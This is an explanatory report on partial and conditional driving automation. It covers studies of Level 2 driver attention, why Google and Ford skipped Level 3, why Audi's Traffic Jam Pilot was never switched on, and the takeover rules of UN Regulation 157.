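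According to Slashdot's summary, *MIT Study*, the cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, and met 8,682 tricky situations. Drivers anticipated 90.6% of these situations and responded in time to another 4.5%, while the remaining 4.9% were classed as "other". The team recorded no slow responses and no misses. The study covered far more driving than the IIHS trial, by people using their own cars, and its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every Level 2 driver soon stops paying attention.

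The sample supports a narrower conclusion. The researchers started from moments when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver failed to notice a hazard, did nothing and came to no harm, the sample would not include it, so the method tends to leave out the failures at issue. The drivers were also Tesla owners who had let researchers film them, and they may have been keener and more careful than the average buyer.

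Even if accurate, a count of zero misses in 8,682 cases cannot rule out a miss rate that would matter in a large fleet. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of cases, or about one miss in 2,900. Autopilot met a tricky situation roughly every 13 miles, so someone who drove 10,000 miles a year with it would meet about 770. At the upper limit, they would miss one about every four years, and 100,000 such drivers would miss about 27,000 a year. Most of those misses might be harmless, and the true rate could be much lower. The calculation also treats the situations as independent, although many came from the same drivers.

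The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the results fell well short of showing that worries about Autopilot were unfounded. Later work from the same MIT programme also gave reason for concern, with Electrek reporting that drivers paid noticeably less attention with Autopilot on.

The two MIT findings can both be true. Drivers may look away more on easy stretches and still return their attention when they see a difficult junction or a lane closure coming. The Volvo drivers had little chance to anticipate what they faced. A system that needs help every 13 miles keeps its driver in practice, as Bainbridge would have predicted. A Level 3 system good enough to sell would have to need help far less often, so Fridman's result may be least informative about Level 3 cars, where driver readiness matters most.

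### When the person may look away

Level 3 follows Bainbridge's advice by leaving the monitoring to an automatic system. Its designers should expect drivers to become absorbed in something else, since Level 2 drivers do even though the rules forbid it.

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compared drivers who had to supervise the car with drivers who did not. The supervising drivers were those in the Volvo tests, about a third of whom crashed when a hazard appeared without warning. The other drivers, in a second experiment, received a takeover request from the car shortly before the hazard came into view. All of them took control, none crashed, and they drove much as they did after a period of manual driving.

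This result is encouraging for Level 3 and suggests that a good warning can help more than a rule to keep watching. But the automated drives lasted less than 15 minutes, and the warning came before the hazard was visible. In many of the simulator studies with worse results, the alarm came at the same time as the hazard, and Pipkorn thinks this timing is the more likely explanation for the difference. The result therefore depends on the car detecting in advance that it will need help, which the Tempe car could not do.

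Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built. By that standard, a Level 3 system may rely on the driver for planned handovers but not in a sudden emergency.

The IIHS trial, the Volvo supervision tests, the Tempe crash and Fridman's study concern whether people watch when they must, while Pipkorn's second experiment and the takeover experiments concern whether they can respond after looking away. None of them followed customers using an approved Level 3 car in daily life, and carmakers have sold few such cars. So we don't yet know how a Level 3 owner behaves after six months, perhaps with one real takeover request in that time.

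### Cameras, alarms and lock-outs

Carmakers try to keep Level 2 drivers attentive in three main ways. The car monitors the driver through a sensor in the wheel or a camera facing the seat, sounds alarms that escalate, and may eventually stop the driver from using the system. Researchers have good evidence that these measures change drivers' behaviour, but less evidence that those drivers are actually paying attention.

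In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 each for a month. None had used a Level 2 system before. Autopilot monitored attention by detecting slight turns of the wheel. If the driver didn't turn the wheel, it flashed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

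The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders in a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). People had learned to nudge the wheel before the alarm grew louder. Around the alerts, they also looked away from the road more often and did more things unrelated to driving. The sensor was also crude, and about half the reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

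There were only 16 lock-outs, and 12 of them came from one driver. The threat of a lock-out seems to have been enough for most drivers, but it evidently didn't change that driver's behavior.

A camera that tracks the head or eyes should be harder to satisfy than a steering sensor, and Reagan and colleagues called for this kind of monitoring after their first trial. Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, uses a driver-facing camera. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB examined how the system performed in two fatal crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed. CNN (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away, and that the monitoring missed glances away from the road.

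The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation in both crashes. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and speeding, and had probably been using a phone. The board found that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement", as quoted in Collision Repair Mag. Two crashes can't show how many others the camera prevented, and alcohol would have impaired the Philadelphia driver in any car. But the crashes do show that a car with a camera can still fail to detect distraction. The NTSB recommended better monitoring and stronger federal performance standards.

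After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said this "begins to address" the earlier weaknesses. Few private owners would accept a supervisor monitoring where they look, and putting a second trained person in every private car is not feasible.

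At Level 3 the camera has to check that the person is awake, in the seat and able to take the wheel, not that they are watching the road. An alarm every time they looked at a film would defeat the purpose of the system. The Tesla and Ford evidence doesn't test this kind of monitoring. Lock-outs are also much less useful, since they work by making the person drive, and someone who has fallen asleep can't drive.

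## Why did Google and Ford decide to skip Level 3?

Google and Ford both said they skipped Level 3 mainly because their own employees had stopped paying attention in test cars. Google made its decision around 2013, and Ford explained its own in February 2017. Both companies then set out to build cars that would never need a passenger to take over. Google's project, now called Waymo, runs such cars as taxis. Ford gave up the attempt in 2022 and now plans to sell a Level 3 system in 2028. The employees in both companies' tests were supposed to watch the road, which a Level 3 driver does not have to do, so their lapses are only indirect evidence about Level 3.

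### Google's commuters

Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) is the company's own account of the trial. In autumn 2012, the team thought its software was good enough for outsiders to try. It found volunteers among Google employees who did not work on the project and gave them Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers drove to the freeway, merged by hand, settled into a single lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they should pay attention "100% of the time", ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that a camera was filming them.

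The volunteers all said the commute had become less tiring, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. A sports-car owner who had scoffed at the idea came to enjoy handing over the dull part of the drive. But the team saw people stop paying attention to the road. While his car was going 65 mph, one man turned around and searched the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. The team concluded that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch between driving and letting the car drive.

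Waymo first showed the videos to the public in October 2017. Dave (2017) reported in the Reuters article *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that the videos showed people napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph. Waymo dated the filmed tests to 2013. The dates are consistent if the trial ran from autumn 2012 into the next year, but the speeds are consistent only if the videos cover just some of the trips.

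The nap is also missing from the 2015 account, although it later became the centre of the story. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, told reporters that the company dropped the project a couple of days after the nap. He had joined in 2015, so he was describing a decision that other people made.

Krafcik said the company had seen motorway driving as a quick way to get a product on the market, with the driver taking over in tricky situations. "What we found was pretty scary," he said of the tests. Drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness", meaning they no longer knew what was happening around the car. After watching the videos, the company judged that a system that alerted drivers to jump in was unsafe.

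He later said at the Frankfurt Auto Show, according to Business Insider, that Google's system, called AutoPilot, was so advanced that people became comfortable too quickly. He thought better engineering might not help, because improving a driver-assistance system would only make people more likely to over-trust it. Google had warned the volunteers that it would take the system away from anyone the cameras caught breaking the rules, but one of them still fell asleep at around 55 mph.

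Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged. In the 2015 account, Waymo calls the difficulty "The Handoff Problem" and cites two studies of it. A Virginia Tech study found that drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and in a NHTSA study from August 2015 some people took up to 17 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers nearly 500 metres in 17 seconds. The NHTSA study is probably the test-track project by Blanco and colleagues, so the 17 seconds may be measured from a mild first notice rather than an urgent alert.

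Google also had a reason to skip Level 3 that was separate from the problem of inattentive drivers. It wanted to carry people who cannot drive, and they could not use a car that might need its passenger to take over. By 2017 Waymo was running a pilot ride service around Phoenix, Arizona, in Chrysler minivans whose only driving controls for passengers were a button to start the ride and a button to ask the car to pull over.

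### Ford's test engineers

Insurance Journal's *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles*, a reprint of a February 2017 Bloomberg report, describes engineers dozing off while monitoring Ford's self-driving prototypes. Ford had tried to rouse them with bells, buzzers, warning lights, vibrating seats and shaking steering wheels, and had put a second engineer in the car to watch the first. Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, said the engineers still struggled to maintain "situational awareness". They were trained observers, he said, but "it's human nature that you start trusting the vehicle more and more".

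Ford told the website Autoblog that reports of its engineers falling asleep were "inaccurate". Brzozowski, in *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars*, notes that Ford did not address the alarms. Ford's statement also conceded that a highly automated car that falls short of full autonomy could give drivers "a false sense of security" and make it hard for them to regain awareness and control.

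Nair's quoted words concern trust and attention, not sleep, so they are compatible with Ford's denial. Bloomberg's reporting is the only source for the claim that engineers dozed, so it is safer to rely on Nair's own description of engineers who stopped feeling that they had to pay attention.

Ford also doubted that people would pay for such a car. In its tests, sensors tracked drivers' eye movements and facial expressions to check that they were alert, but the drivers found the reminders incessant. Nair described the car as "yelling at you all the time". Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, thought owners would wonder why they had paid extra if they had to "be alert and pay attention".

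That complaint fits Level 2 better. It would apply to a Level 3 car only if the car asked for help often.

Ford planned to launch cars without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021, only for ride-hailing and ride-sharing fleets. It had just announced that it would invest $1 billion over five years in Argo AI, a start-up founded by former leaders of the self-driving teams at Google and Uber. So Ford, like Google, was changing who its customers would be as well as the level of automation. A fleet operator can keep its cars to mapped streets and send someone out when one gets stuck, but a private buyer expects to drive anywhere, which would not be possible in a car without a steering wheel.

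### Ten seconds, thirty seconds or two minutes

Volvo Cars sided with Google and Ford, though it still meant to sell cars to private owners. It planned to introduce in 2020 an XC90 with a self-driving system that would need no human intervention. The steering wheel would retract while the car drove itself and come back out when the owner wanted to drive.

Volvo's chief executive, Hakan Samuelsson, rejected the short warnings that other carmakers were planning. "We don't believe in five seconds, 10 seconds," he told Bloomberg. He said research showed that someone busy with something else needs "two minutes or more" to take over, which "really rules out Level 3".

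Samuelsson did not name the research, and the experiments on takeover time do not support his figure. The slowest average in the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected was just under 20 seconds, and even the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues measured settled within about 40 seconds. He may have been thinking of drivers waking from deep sleep, whom researchers have hardly studied.

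He had two better arguments. One was that no sensor had enough range to give a distracted driver time to prepare. The other was that Level 3 could make it unclear who was liable for a crash. Volvo had promised to accept responsibility for crashes by its self-driving cars, and he thought a carmaker could not be "a bit responsible".

The companies defending Level 3 disagreed about how much warning a driver needs. Audi planned to give ten seconds. Its Traffic Jam Pilot would work at up to 35 mph and slow to a stop in its lane if the driver didn't respond. Scott Keogh, president of Audi of America, defended Level 3 mainly as a way to win customers over, saying that moving through the levels helped people understand and trust the technology, "as opposed to going straight to the moonshot". This doesn't resolve the worry that a distracted person will take over badly, although Audi's low speed limit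 does reduce the danger.

Amnon Shashua, co-founder and chief technical officer of Mobileye, which supplied driving technology to Audi, BMW and Honda, preferred 30 seconds' notice. "You can even go to sleep and the car can wake you up," he said. Nissan and Honda were working on systems that would give that much notice and could pull over if nobody took the wheel.

The longer the warning, the further ahead the car has to recognise a problem.

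| Warning time | Who proposed or claimed it | Distance at 35 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Audi | 156 m | 291 m |
| 30 seconds | Shashua | 469 m | 872 m |
| 2 minutes | Samuelsson | 1,878 m | 3,487 m |

Sensors usually have a range of 200 to 300 metres, which is easily enough for Audi's ten-second handover in a traffic jam but barely enough at 65 mph. A thirty-second handover is realistic only when it is planned. If there is a crash ahead, the car has to deal with it itself, at least until the driver is ready.

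Shashua's answer concedes much of the critics' case, because a car that lets its driver sleep, keeps driving for half a minute after a takeover request and then parks itself if the driver doesn't wake up is most of the way to Level 4. Shashua also thought takeover requests should be "quite rare", because one every ten minutes would be annoying even with 30 seconds' notice. But if requests were rare, drivers would lack practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

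Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told a congressional hearing the same week that there was some evidence Level 3 might increase crashes, but not enough to justify prohibiting it.

### Do these lapses count against Level 3?

According to Business Insider, Google's volunteers had to keep their eyes on the road, as Level 2 drivers must. Ford's engineers were test drivers whose job was to catch a prototype's mistakes. A Google commuter who put on make-up was neglecting her duty to watch the road, but a Level 3 system would be designed to let her look away.

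Most of what the two companies saw is therefore stronger evidence against Level 2, especially hands-free systems, than against Level 3. Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor who studies how people work with automated cars, criticized Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and similar systems on those grounds. She called any reliance on a human to step in at a safety-critical moment "a red herring", because people will never do it reliably enough.

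Some of the behaviour Google saw in its tests would also be a problem at Level 3, where the driver must still be able to respond. One employee volunteer fell asleep and another turned around to search the back seat, though both had signed a promise to pay attention, knew they were on camera and could have lost the use of the system. Private owners who are allowed to look away, with no employer checking the footage, have less reason to stay ready and would probably nap at least as often.

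In its account of the trial, Waymo doesn't say how many people took part, how far they drove or how many lapsed, so we can't tell how often drivers would lapse. One sleeper among ten volunteers would be much more alarming than one among several hundred. A camera can also detect a sleeping driver more easily than a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

The videos are weaker evidence about the takeover itself. They showed what drivers did before being asked to take over, and the company inferred from this that they would respond badly to an alert. Neither Waymo's 2015 account nor the Reuters report describes a test in which the team gave a distracted commuter several seconds' notice and measured the response. Google relied on other people's studies for evidence about that response. Later takeover experiments gave mixed results, although every driver who got a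 warning in Pipkorn's test-track study avoided the hazard.

Ford's trouble with alarms also applies mostly to supervised driving, because a Level 3 car doesn't need to warn its driver for looking away.

Companies that skipped Level 3 still needed people to watch their automated cars. While Waymo and others developed driverless cars, they put employees behind the wheel to catch mistakes. Business Insider reported that backup drivers still sat in the cars of Waymo One, the ride service that the company launched in 2018. For years, Waymo relied on trained staff for the monitoring it had decided its customers could not do. Uber also relied on a safety operator before the Tempe crash.

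Google and Ford had enough evidence to justify not selling a car that depends on its owner's supervision. The same evidence showed that some owners of Level 3 cars would be asleep or out of position when the car signaled them to take over. Whether that rules out Level 3 depends on what the car does when the driver doesn't respond, which neither company's tests addressed.

### What became of the two decisions

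Waymo now runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It has stopped for now on freeways, where Google's commuters began. California barred it from freeways on 11 November 2026 after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets and recalled more than 4,400 vehicles (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*) for a software fix, while its service on city streets continued. A Level 3 car would hand control to its driver at roadworks like these, but Waymo's cars have no driver to take over.

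Ford never released its cars without steering wheels. In 2022 it closed Argo AI and cancelled its plans for fully self-driving cars, which Doug Field, a senior executive, described at the time as "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Transport Topics, *Ford Hints at Robotaxis With Plans for Eyes-Off-Road Tech*, 2026).

By then Ford was selling BlueCruise, a Level 2 system it had launched in 2021, the year it had once set as its target for a driverless car. George (2026) explains in *Ford's $30,000 EV Truck Platform Will Get Eyes-Off Driving In 2028* that BlueCruise drivers may take their hands off the wheel on more than 130,000 miles of approved highways but must watch the road. Ford was therefore relying on its customers to stay attentive, which Nair had said even trained engineers found hard. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated suggest that his concern was justified.

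Fields's commercial worry has held up less well. Ford charges $495 a year for BlueCruise, which requires owners to "be alert and pay attention". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘The price is really the point’* that drivers have covered more than a billion hands-free miles with it.

In January 2026, Ford (2026) announced that Level 3 eyes-off driving would be "road ready in 2028" on its new low-cost electric platform. Field told Transport Topics that drivers would be able to hold video meetings or watch entertainment on the road. Ford was still deciding whether to charge once, by the mile or by subscription. He expected the system to be available in cars starting in the $30,000s, while most competitors were putting theirs in cars costing $70,000 to $100,000. General Motors also aims for 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac Escalade.

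Field did not rule out robotaxis, and said "how far we take L3" would determine Ford's long-term strategy. In 2017 Ford had planned to skip Level 3 and start with robotaxis, but it now hopes Level 3 might lead to them.

Ford's January announcement covers cost, hardware and access, but not the handover problem that Nair described. Sensors and software have improved a great deal since 2017, and Ford has years of data from BlueCruise, so it may have good reasons for changing its mind. But it has not said publicly how its Level 3 system would wake a sleeping driver or what the car would do if that failed.

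The first vehicle on the new platform is the Fathom, a $28,350 electric pickup due in 2027 that will start at Level 2. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that its new version of BlueCruise will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp while the driver watches. Latitude AI, a Ford subsidiary formed with staff from Argo AI, developed the new version.

Sammy Omari, who runs Latitude AI, told Lichtenberg that Ford's customers are older than car buyers in China, with its truck buyers averaging 55, and gave this as a reason to move gradually. Keogh made much the same argument for Audi in 2017, when Ford took the opposite view.

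The 2028 date had not changed as of early December 2026, according to CFi.CN's *福特2.8万电动皮卡自研AI驾驶系统 成本降30%普及高端辅助* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial portal. But the first Fathoms may not be able to use the Level 3 system. Perez, in *Ford's $29,000 Fathom Will Have Hands-Free Driving*, reports that the truck will need additional sensors even for door-to-door hands-free driving, and that Ford has given no date or price for them. Level 3, which lets the driver stop watching the road, will probably require at least as many sensors.

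## Why was Audi's Traffic Jam Pilot never switched on?

In 2017, the year Ford publicly rejected Level 3, Audi presented a car designed around it. German law had just given drivers permission to use such a system, but Audi had no ordinary way to get a car approved for sale with one. Audi gave up on the system for that model in April 2020, eight weeks before a United Nations forum adopted the missing approval rule. The lack of that rule explains why nobody could buy Traffic Jam Pilot in 2017, but it doesn't fully explain why Audi stopped when it did, or why it apparently never applied for the exemption it had talked about.

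### What Audi announced

Audi (2017) presented the fourth-generation A8 on 11 July 2017. With Traffic Jam Pilot on, the car would start, accelerate, steer and brake by itself in slow traffic at up to 60 km/h, on roads with a physical barrier between the carriageways. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel and, where national law allowed, watch the on-board television. Audi added a laser scanner to the usual radar, camera and ultrasonic sensors, and said it was the first carmaker to do so. It planned to phase the system into production from 2018.

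Traffic Jam Pilot could operate only in narrow conditions. *Audi's autonomous driving future* (Taylor, 2017) lists footpaths, merging traffic, cross traffic and roundabouts among the things that ruled out its use. According to SlashGear's *2019 Audi A8 Level 3 Autonomy First-Drive*, the car also checked a map to confirm it was still on a motorway and needed a queue of cars in the next lane. It prompted the driver to take over when the jam began to clear. A camera tracked the driver's head and eyes, and Just Auto reported that the car would also prompt a takeover if the driver's eyes stayed closed for long.

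The driver then had ten seconds to take over. SlashGear's reviewer deliberately ignored the request. The car slowed down and sounded an alert, tugged at the seat belt with increasing force, and jolted the brakes. Finally it stopped, switched on its hazard lights and called the emergency services. The reviewer thought ten seconds was more than enough, but had been waiting for the alarm, and a driver absorbed in a film might react more slowly.

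The low speed made the handover much less risky. The laser scanner had a range of 80 metres, which a car at 60 km/h covers in under five seconds, so the scanner alone could not give ten seconds' notice of an obstacle. But a car at that speed can stop in about 35 metres with fairly firm braking (4 m/s²), so the A8 could deal with a stationary vehicle without the driver's help. It needed the driver mainly for gradual changes, such as the end of a jam, when stopping in the lane is awkward because the surrounding traffic is speeding up.

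Taylor rode in a pre-production car in heavy traffic around Düsseldorf in September 2017. He praised its smooth driving and noticed that it kept to the edge of its lane to leave room for emergency vehicles. But the system dropped out frequently, partly because it could not interpret a road with traffic moving the same way on the other side of a crash barrier, so an owner on such a road would have had little uninterrupted time to watch television.

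### Permission to use and permission to sell

Traffic Jam Pilot needed two kinds of permission. Traffic law had to allow drivers to use it on the road, and it needed type approval, also called homologation, in which an authority checks a model's design against technical rules before the manufacturer may sell it. In 2017 Germany could grant only the first by itself.

According to the reinsurer Gen Re, the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed an amendment to the Road Traffic Act on 30 March 2017, and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, approved it on 12 May. The amendment took effect on 21 June, according to the German transport ministry (BMV), less than three weeks before Audi's presentation. Under the act, the driver may turn away from the road while the system drives, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances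 show that it can no longer be used as intended. Before the amendment, a driver who looked away risked being found negligent.

Germany could not write its own technical rules for cars, because EU law covers them and relies largely on UN regulations. UN Regulation 79, on steering, prohibited continuous automated steering above 10 km/h, a limit that allowed for parking but was far too slow for a motorway jam. The German act also applied only to systems that met international technical rules in force in Germany or held an exemption under EU law. The act therefore gave drivers the right to look away from the road while using such a system, but no manufacturer yet had approval to sell a car with one.

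The German federal government explained the slow pace in its review of the act, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021). Simply lifting the UN ban would have allowed many kinds of automated steering without any safety requirements. A UN working group therefore first wrote rules for steering functions that the driver supervises, such as lane keeping, and then turned to Level 3.

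The way around Regulation 79 was to get an exemption. Article 20 of the EU's type-approval directive allowed a member state to support approval of new technology that the existing rules did not cover, and defend it before a committee of the other states. Mercedes-Benz had already used an exemption for the automatic lane changes in its E-Class. "We will probably seek an exemption," Thorsten Leonhardt, Audi's specialist in the law on automated driving, told Taylor in September 2017.

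Audi apparently never applied for approval of Traffic Jam Pilot. In April 2021, the German government wrote that, to its knowledge, no manufacturer had applied for approval of a Level 3 car and nobody had used the exemption. It added that case-by-case approval had been possible at any time.

The government was reviewing its own law and had some reason to attribute the delay to the industry. Even if an exemption was "possible", it is unclear how long the other member states would have taken to agree, or whether they would have limited the number of cars. The European Commission issued guidelines for such exemptions only in November 2018, and the lane-change function was a much smaller step than eyes-off driving. Even so, Audi had identified the exemption as its likely route, so the lack of an application weakens its later claim that approval was impossible.

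### From the launch to the cancellation

Mirko Reuter, in charge of vehicle functions and innovation at Audi, told DeGasperi (2017) of the Australian trade journal GoAutoNews that the company had planned the A8 for Level 3 from the start and had expected the law to change sooner. "Right now we cannot sell something to the customer that's not homologated," he said. Audi hoped to install the hardware from mid-2018.

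Reuter said a launch required a legal framework, an approval procedure, and thorough testing in each market. Testing alone would take at least a little over half a year because it had to cover both winter and summer. He was certain Germany would be the first country to allow the system. China looked harder because pedestrians walk along many of the roads where Audi might have wanted to offer it.

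Mid-2018 passed without a launch. The German motoring club ADAC still wrote in *Automatisiertes Fahren* (July 2019) that the first cars with automated driving functions were due shortly. In March 2020, the UN working group submitted a draft rule for Level 3 motorway systems to its parent group for a vote. Audi gave up on Traffic Jam Pilot in April.

Automotive News Europe reported the decision on 28 April 2020, and *Audi Traffic Jam Pilot Level 3 Driving Assistance Tech Delayed* (Lindland, 2020) summarised it the same day. *Audi A8 won't bring Traffic Jam Pilot this generation* (Chan, 2020) reports that Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, Audi's head of technical development, gave two reasons. He said there was no legal framework for Level 3, so no carmaker could get a production model approved with such a system "anywhere in the world". He also said the A8 had "already gone through a substantial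 part of its model life cycle", with a facelift due the following year. Audi gave the same reasons in a statement to the trade publication that was the source for Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020).

"Anywhere in the world" was an overstatement. Japan had changed its laws to allow approval of Level 3 cars from that same month, and Honda later obtained approval there.

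The UN forum adopted its rule, Regulation 157, on 24 June 2020, and it came into force on 22 January 2021. The regulation covered traffic at up to 60 km/h on motorway-type roads with a barrier between the carriageways, almost exactly the conditions Audi had announced three years earlier.

### Regulation, money, liability or time

The regulatory explanation is the best documented, with support from the German act, Regulation 79 and the dated record of the UN's work. It explains why the system was missing in 2017 and 2018, at least for a company unwilling to try for an exemption. It explains the April 2020 decision less well, because Audi very likely knew by then that a rule was close. Manufacturers' associations take part in the UN forum as advisers.

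Audi's statements support the argument about the A8's model life. If testing had started only when the rule came into force, the system could not have reached customers before the second half of 2021, about four years after the car's launch. But Audi could have done some of the testing in advance, and the facelifted A8 was due the same year, so the timing made a launch unattractive but not impossible.

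Audi probably kept the system switched off for financial reasons. It told Autovista24 that it also had to consider development costs, the share of buyers expected to order the system, and demand in each country. An expensive option that works only in motorway jams, on a saloon with few years left on sale, would sell too few units to spread those costs widely. Audi published no figures, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

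The evidence that hardware costs contributed to the cancellation is weaker. System Plus, a company that takes products apart to estimate their cost, found that semiconductors made up 60% of the cost of Traffic Jam Pilot, which used four different processors. Electrek's *Audi gives up plan for hands-off autonomy for next A8* reports these findings and links them to the cancellation. But a percentage doesn't show whether the total was too high, and Audi did not publicly blame the chips.

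Liability is the least documented explanation. In 2017 Reuter said that Audi would be responsible if the car caused a crash while driving itself, although Audi told SlashGear's reviewer that responsibility during the ten-second handover still had to be defined. Unnamed sources later told Automotive News Europe that company lawyers had warned executives against Level 3. According to Chan, the lawyers argued that even if the system was 99.9% safe on delivery, Audi would still be liable if owners didn't service their cars properly. Motor Authority adds that the lawyers were worried about misuse. These warnings are plausible, and they fit Audi's decision to concentrate on Level 2, where the driver remains responsible. But nobody has published the advice, and Rothenpieler did not say that it was the deciding reason.

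The system may also not have been ready. The German government suggested that manufacturers had held back partly because of the effort needed to reach technical maturity while the requirements were still under discussion. Audi similarly told Autovista24 that test findings and changing legal requirements had made the launch hard to plan. The frequent dropouts Taylor experienced fit this explanation, although they happened in a pre-production car more than two years before the cancellation.

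These causes most likely combined. The legal gap lasted through the A8's best sales years, and by 2020 Audi no longer expected enough sales to justify finishing the system. Audi did not publicly cite the handover problem as a reason. No customer ever received a takeover request from Traffic Jam Pilot, so its failure is evidence about law and cost but provides almost none about whether drivers would have responded in time.

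### What buyers got instead

Customers got a car with Level 2 assistance, which they had to supervise. Audi left out some of the parts needed for Level 3, though accounts differ on which. DeGasperi reported that the first cars would lack the laser-scanning hardware, while Taylor wrote that they would have most of the Level 3 equipment but not the driver camera. Reuter said that early buyers would not be able to upgrade later.

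Audi decided not to offer Traffic Jam Pilot in the United States. According to Digital Trends, Audi cited drivers' misunderstanding of automated systems, laws that differed from state to state, and too much variation in road signs and lane markings. The US A8 had adaptive cruise control with limited steering assistance, but it lacked the driver camera and the touch-sensitive steering wheel. Motor Authority reports that it also lacked the backup steering and braking.

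Audi said in 2020 that it still believed in the technology. Its Level 3 work was to move to Car.Software, a new division of its parent company, Volkswagen Group. But Rothenpieler said that "the euphoria in the auto industry around Level 3 has subsided substantially".

Six years later, Audi still had no approved Level 3 system in Germany. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports two approvals from the national authority as of April 2026, and the systems on offer came from Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Both companies had by then announced that they were dropping Level 3 from their flagship saloons. Volkswagen Group was preparing to put Level 4 robotaxis into service with business customers in 2026.

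## What must a Level 3 car do to be approved, and who is liable while it drives?

UN Regulation 157, adopted eight weeks after Audi gave up on Traffic Jam Pilot, sets out what a Level 3 car must be able to do before a manufacturer can sell it in Europe, Japan and several dozen other countries. The regulation covers the car's design, while national law determines whether the driver may look away and who pays for a crash. Some countries have barely begun to decide those questions.

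*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) calls a Level 3 motorway system an "automated lane keeping system". Its main text took effect on 4 January 2023, and the UN has since amended parts of it. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles of every size.

### Where the system may run

The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, which in practice means motorways and similar roads. It is off each time the car starts, and the driver must switch it on deliberately. Before it takes over, the car must confirm that the driver is belted in and available, that its sensors and data recorder work, and that the weather and road are suitable. If any of these conditions lapses, the car must normally ask the driver immediately to take over.

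The manufacturer must also show that the sensors will perform as required throughout the system's lifetime despite wear and ageing. Audi's lawyers had reportedly worried about liability when owners neglect servicing, and this requirement gives that worry some basis.

### Checking on the driver

The car issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. A seated driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples include blinking, deliberately moving the head or body, and using a control that only the driver can reach.

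If the car cannot confirm two signs that the driver is available, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver still does nothing, the car must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds, then wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. If a driver falls asleep and the manufacturer uses each interval in full, about 55 seconds can pass before the car starts braking. At 130 km/h, the car would drive itself about two kilometres in that time. A camera that detects closed eyes could react much sooner.

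These checks can show that the driver is awake, but not that they know what the traffic is doing. The regulation deals with distraction mainly by requiring the car to cut off films and games on its built-in screens when it issues a takeover request. It has no similar requirement for handheld phones, although handheld devices slow takeovers more than fixed screens do.

### An unanswered takeover request

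The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there if the driver doesn't respond. For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or an approaching ambulance, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. Technical failures also trigger a demand, as does a driver who uses the indicator or presses a pedal hard enough.

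The table shows what happens when the driver does not respond to a takeover request, assuming that the car holds its speed until the stopping manoeuvre begins and then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal upper limit for that manoeuvre.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered from 60 km/h | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, cuts off films and keeps driving | 0 m | 0 m |
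| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to stop, switches on the hazard lamps and makes the warning more urgent | 167 m | 361 m |
| About 14 s (60 km/h) or 19 s (130 km/h) | Comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |
| Afterwards | Switches the system off, leaves the hazard lamps on and stays put until someone drives | | |

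The driver cannot use the system again until the car has been restarted.

The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, and a manufacturer may allow more. The car may slow down during this time, but normally it may not stop. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, it may begin the stopping manoeuvre immediately. Under SAE's standard, the driver should react to a burst tyre even without a request, whereas the UN rule requires the car to aim for a safe handover in that case too.

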